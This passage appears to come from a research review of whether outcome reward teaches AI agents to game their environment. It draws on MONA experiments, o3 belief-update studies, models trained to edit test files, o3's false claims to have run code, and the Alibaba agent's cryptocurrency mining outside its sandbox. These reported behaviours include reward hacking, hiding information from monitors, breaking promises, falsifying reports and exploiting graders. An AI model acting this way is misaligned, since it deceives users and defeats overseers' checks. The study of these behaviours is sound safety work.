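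The monitor's penalty evidently wasn't needed to make the model hide nationality, which complicates Farquhar and colleagues' description of this as a model learning to evade its monitor. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The prospect of later reward explains why the model conveyed the information.

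The third environment resembles Sokoban. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can hack this setup by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If the intended route took 10 moves and the hack took 30, their total rewards would be 0.90 and 1.70. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so training encourages it only if the later reward counts towards it.

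This agent is a small program that calculates the value of each action directly, so the researchers could vary how many steps ahead it was optimized. It blocked the camera when this horizon was long enough, but not under MONA, which uses a horizon of one step. For the main result, however, they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task well, which brought it closer to hacking. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Under MONA, the agent misses the second reward here, and it may fail the whole task if the approval is poor.

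The comparison bears on whether outcome reward teaches models to act for the sake of later states. In each environment, both methods used the same tasks and feedback, and the main difference was whether later reward could be credited to earlier actions. The hack appeared only when it could. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that an action under MONA has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, while an action under ordinary training has one on all of them. A MONA model can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

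Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to contain a profitable hack, so the results show that ordinary training can teach a model to use one, but not how often this happens. The two language-model tasks have only two steps, and neither includes a tool call within a reasoning trace. For the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. Both methods received a score at each step, whereas some agents are rewarded only at the end. With a single final reward, the score would depend on the tests only through what happened afterwards, and nothing would directly require them to be correct, so the incentive to write convenient tests could be even stronger.

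MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the second step of the programming task, a model can still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A model trained with MONA also wouldn't readily learn a good strategy that its overseer couldn't recognize as good. The paper's example is the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

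MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of a model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The first model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because tone affected the frozen model's decisions. Agent developers often want to score intermediate steps automatically, for instance by continuing from each step several times and counting the successes. This assigns credit more precisely, but it also restores the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

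## What frontier models and training runs have shown

The MONA experiments compared two ways of crediting the same actions, in environments where researchers had deliberately included a hack. Evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, rarely comes from such controlled comparisons, because companies mostly publish tests of finished models and accounts of things that went wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of such accounts called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The list has scores for how far each agent went and how much it concealed, but not for what caused the behaviour.

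For a case to support the idea that outcome reward teaches models to act on their surroundings, the model must have changed something outside its own text, the change must have helped it obtain reward, and there must be evidence that training produced the behaviour. Most well-known cases fail at least one of these conditions.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

When a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3, which OpenAI trained to call tools within its reasoning. All four came from one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

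Models sometimes recognize a test when the prompt states the grader's preference, which would be the simplest way to change their beliefs. In one trace, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the checkpoints on synthetic documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, from an imaginary world in which a claim is true. One claim was that OpenAI's graders prefer Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, a compact notation, over code with for-loops. The documents, about 4,600 per claim, described what somebody rewards or prefers and never how a model responds, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

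One belief at a time turned out to be ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Each fine-tuned copy therefore learned two opposing preferences, and a second copy learned the reverse pair. Let R₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops, and R₂ the share when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

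gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = log(R / (1 − R))

A positive gap means the grader's preference is stronger than the users'. Using log odds keeps the measure meaningful when a habit is already very common or very rare. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% and a rise from 90% to 97.3% both quadruple the odds, so each gives a gap of 1.39.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attributed this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

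For o3, they compared those three parties and a fictional EU law in pairs. The law served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. With six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions, they had to fine-tune 36 copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the three gaps involving the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the other three changed comparatively little.

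The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other tests. One of these, a set of programming exercises in a realistic agent environment, is the closest of the four to ordinary tool use. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differed. The models may recall the synthetic documents less often in such settings, or the environment may elicit less concern with the grader.

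### A promise not to edit files

Quotation marks and for-loops harm nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this task, a supervisor asks the model to promise never to use a file-editing tool, and the model then has to break its word to complete the coding assignment. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

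| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behaviour, while learning that it rewards honesty changed it drastically. The late checkpoint apparently acts by default much as it would if it believed the grader rewarded completion. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

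In one rollout, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge is cherry-picked, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but that an honest admission would leave the unit tests failing and the grader would mark it down. It made the promise and edited the file anyway. A second test, in which the model has to falsify figures in a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

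Editing the file is an action on the environment, and the model did it far more often when it believed the edit would be rewarded. It is harder to tell whether training is the cause. All the checkpoints come from one run, so something in that run changed the model, but later checkpoints might only have absorbed the documents better. The pairs without the grader don't fully rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and EU law will show a small gap however well it remembers what each favors. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately and found that none accounted for the rise.

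Even if reinforcement learning made o3 think more about its grader, the tool calls may not be the cause. No parallel run left out the tools, and none credited actions differently, as one did in the MONA experiments. Training on single-answer episodes might have had the same effect, and the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues that varied training favours general strategies would apply there too. The evidence also comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and vigji did not find the same rise in Olmo 3.

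Simpler measurements on o3 show less change. On tests designed to draw out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their traces and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. Both also searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples. These rates are high but hardly differ between the two checkpoints, so the evidence for growth over the run comes largely from the belief experiment. OpenAI did find that metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. It notes that such reasoning is not harmful in itself.

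### Models that learned to edit their tests

The same paper contains a less prominent case that meets all three conditions. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reward depended on whether the solution passed unit tests, and nobody supervised how the model reached it. Both models learned to bypass the tasks by modifying the test files. Those files lie outside the model's text, changing them earned reward, and the training run produced the behavior.

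Redwood supplied these models as examples of reward hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces the same result. They can help show whether the models learned a narrow trick or a broader tendency to act on what graders like. A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to change its coding style when it learned what graders like. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models before and after the training. On short Python problems, the average difference in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests that at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader.

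Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the measurements. On the promise task, though, Kimi K2.5's gaps were smaller or negative after the training, with wide margins of error.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differs between environments that are easier and harder to hack. This difference grew during training. When researchers steered the model against its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore contributing to reward, which could not have been established by counting suspicious remarks in reasoning traces. The extra reward did not necessarily come from tampering, since a model that understands its grader may also be better at legitimate work.

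### When the account doesn't match the environment

Transluce, a research laboratory, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations, it claimed that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and had copied the result into its answer.

A false claim of this kind doesn't affect the environment, but it may mislead the user. Outcome reward could allow this behaviour to develop without directly favouring it. In the Utzon example, a model that wrote "a search confirms this" without searching would still have earned +1 for answering 2003, because the checking program compares only the year. If a human rater scores the response, an invented calculation might even raise the score by making the answer look more reliable.

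Transluce offered several possible causes. One was that rewarding correct answers encourages guessing. Another was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it no longer had the information it needed to explain how it had reached an answer. The second explanation does not require training to have rewarded deception. People also often write that they ran code on their laptops, so a model that fills a gap with the most likely continuation would make a similar claim. Transluce tested a finished model from outside and could not compare training runs, so it could not tell which of these explanations was right.

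In OpenAI's own tests of factual knowledge, o3 made more claims than its predecessor o1, and so made both more correct claims and more false ones. A reward that gives no credit for abstaining would be expected to have this effect, as with Search-R1's tendency to answer rather than abstain. But o1 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the reward was the cause.

### The mining incident at Alibaba

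In the most widely reported case, a model clearly acted on its surroundings. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the development of ROME, an open agent for programming and other multi-step work. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, some consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code.

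The model's logs showed that it had started these actions itself. In one instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. The team also found that processors meant for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either. The team's software runs each task in its own sandbox with limited network access, so the agent had acted outside the boundary the developers assumed was there.

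The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Under the definition by Everitt and colleagues, a side effect isn't instrumental, because it doesn't improve the agent's expected reward. The team also writes that the actions were not required to complete the tasks, so mining looks like a side effect, and there is no evidence that it was instrumental.

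An unnecessary action can still help, so the statement doesn't quite rule out a reward for mining. The team could test for one by comparing the scores of rollouts that included mining with those of similar rollouts that didn't, and by checking whether mining became more common during training. The account of the incident includes neither comparison. According to the account, mining diverted computing power from training and raised the company's costs, but this didn't necessarily lower the agent's score. Even if mining was linked to higher scores or became more common, it might not have improved the scores, since the work on trait hitchhiking showed that a habit can spread by accompanying success without causing it.

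It isn't clear which model did the mining. *Let It Flow* refers to reinforcement learning records and to behaviour that appears during "iterative RL optimization", which suggests ROME itself. But the account opens with the team generating trajectories, and it appears in a section on preparing safety data, before the description of ROME's training. Elsewhere in the paper, the team explains that it collected trajectories by running several agent frameworks with different language models. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's reinforcement learning could not have caused it.

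The incident drew little attention until March 2026, when Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported it to a wide audience. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions. Online, one reader called the incident the first confirmed case of a language model going rogue for instrumental reasons in a real setting, and guessed that the agent was trying to get money to help with its task. Others objected that the team mentions no such motive, and some doubted that the agent was responsible.

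An explanation attributed to Alibaba then circulated on X. According to it, the model's task was a security audit of a server with abnormal processor use, and the model simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining was a misguided attempt at the task, not an attempt to acquire resources. But this explanation fits poorly with violations that recurred across multiple runs, and it doesn't account for the outside connection.

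Whatever the cause, the team responded by building tasks with hidden security pitfalls, such as a code-editing assignment that steers the agent towards altering protected system files as a shortcut. It then produced example solutions that avoid the pitfalls and used them in later training. Developers can do this without knowing why an agent misbehaved, but then they can't be sure that the new examples address the cause.

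### Finding the answers

Read-only tools can also give a model an unintended way to score well. Anthropic corrected the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding what it calls unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Some of the answers had leaked onto pages that the model could reach. An improved check flagged 11 such solutions for the multi-agent version. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its BrowseComp score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

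The score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73% when Anthropic marked three more solutions as incorrect. A drop of 0.24 points for three questions implies a test of about 1,250 questions, so the leaked answers hardly affected the result. The model found them on pages that already existed and did not change the environment. Finding a leaked answer would help on any test that scores only the answer, but the corrections don't connect the behaviour to training, because an agent that searches persistently will sometimes come across an answer key without looking for one.

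GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, showed more initiative. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested the model before its release and found that it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Like the first of two dependent searches, these submissions were useful for what the model learned from them, but they also attacked the scoring system. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This behaviour would clearly help to obtain a high score, but METR evaluated a trained model, so its results can't show which part of the training taught the behaviour or whether the training included similar tests.

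### How much the rates differ

Outcome reward on tool-using tasks doesn't appear to lead to a fixed amount of misconduct, since two successive OpenAI models misbehaved at very different rates. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their limits when a task is hard or impossible, using a test based on an earlier incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, exceeded its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal while continuing to train capable agents. It is unclear from the figures how OpenAI did it, but the change could have come from better-protected checkers, different rewards, additional safety training or all of these.

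Capability doesn't seem to explain these differences. The UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating that included searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated systems and probing evaluation software. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. The models failed to acknowledge their cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

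Training with tools can also change behavior that the reward does not measure. For example, training a model to search can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, according to research presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Low rates of cheating should also be read with caution, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 was told of a conflict between its grader and its user, it treated the conflict as an evaluation and submitted code in the style the user wanted. A model optimizing only for its grader's approval would have done the same if it thought the grader was checking for loyalty to users.
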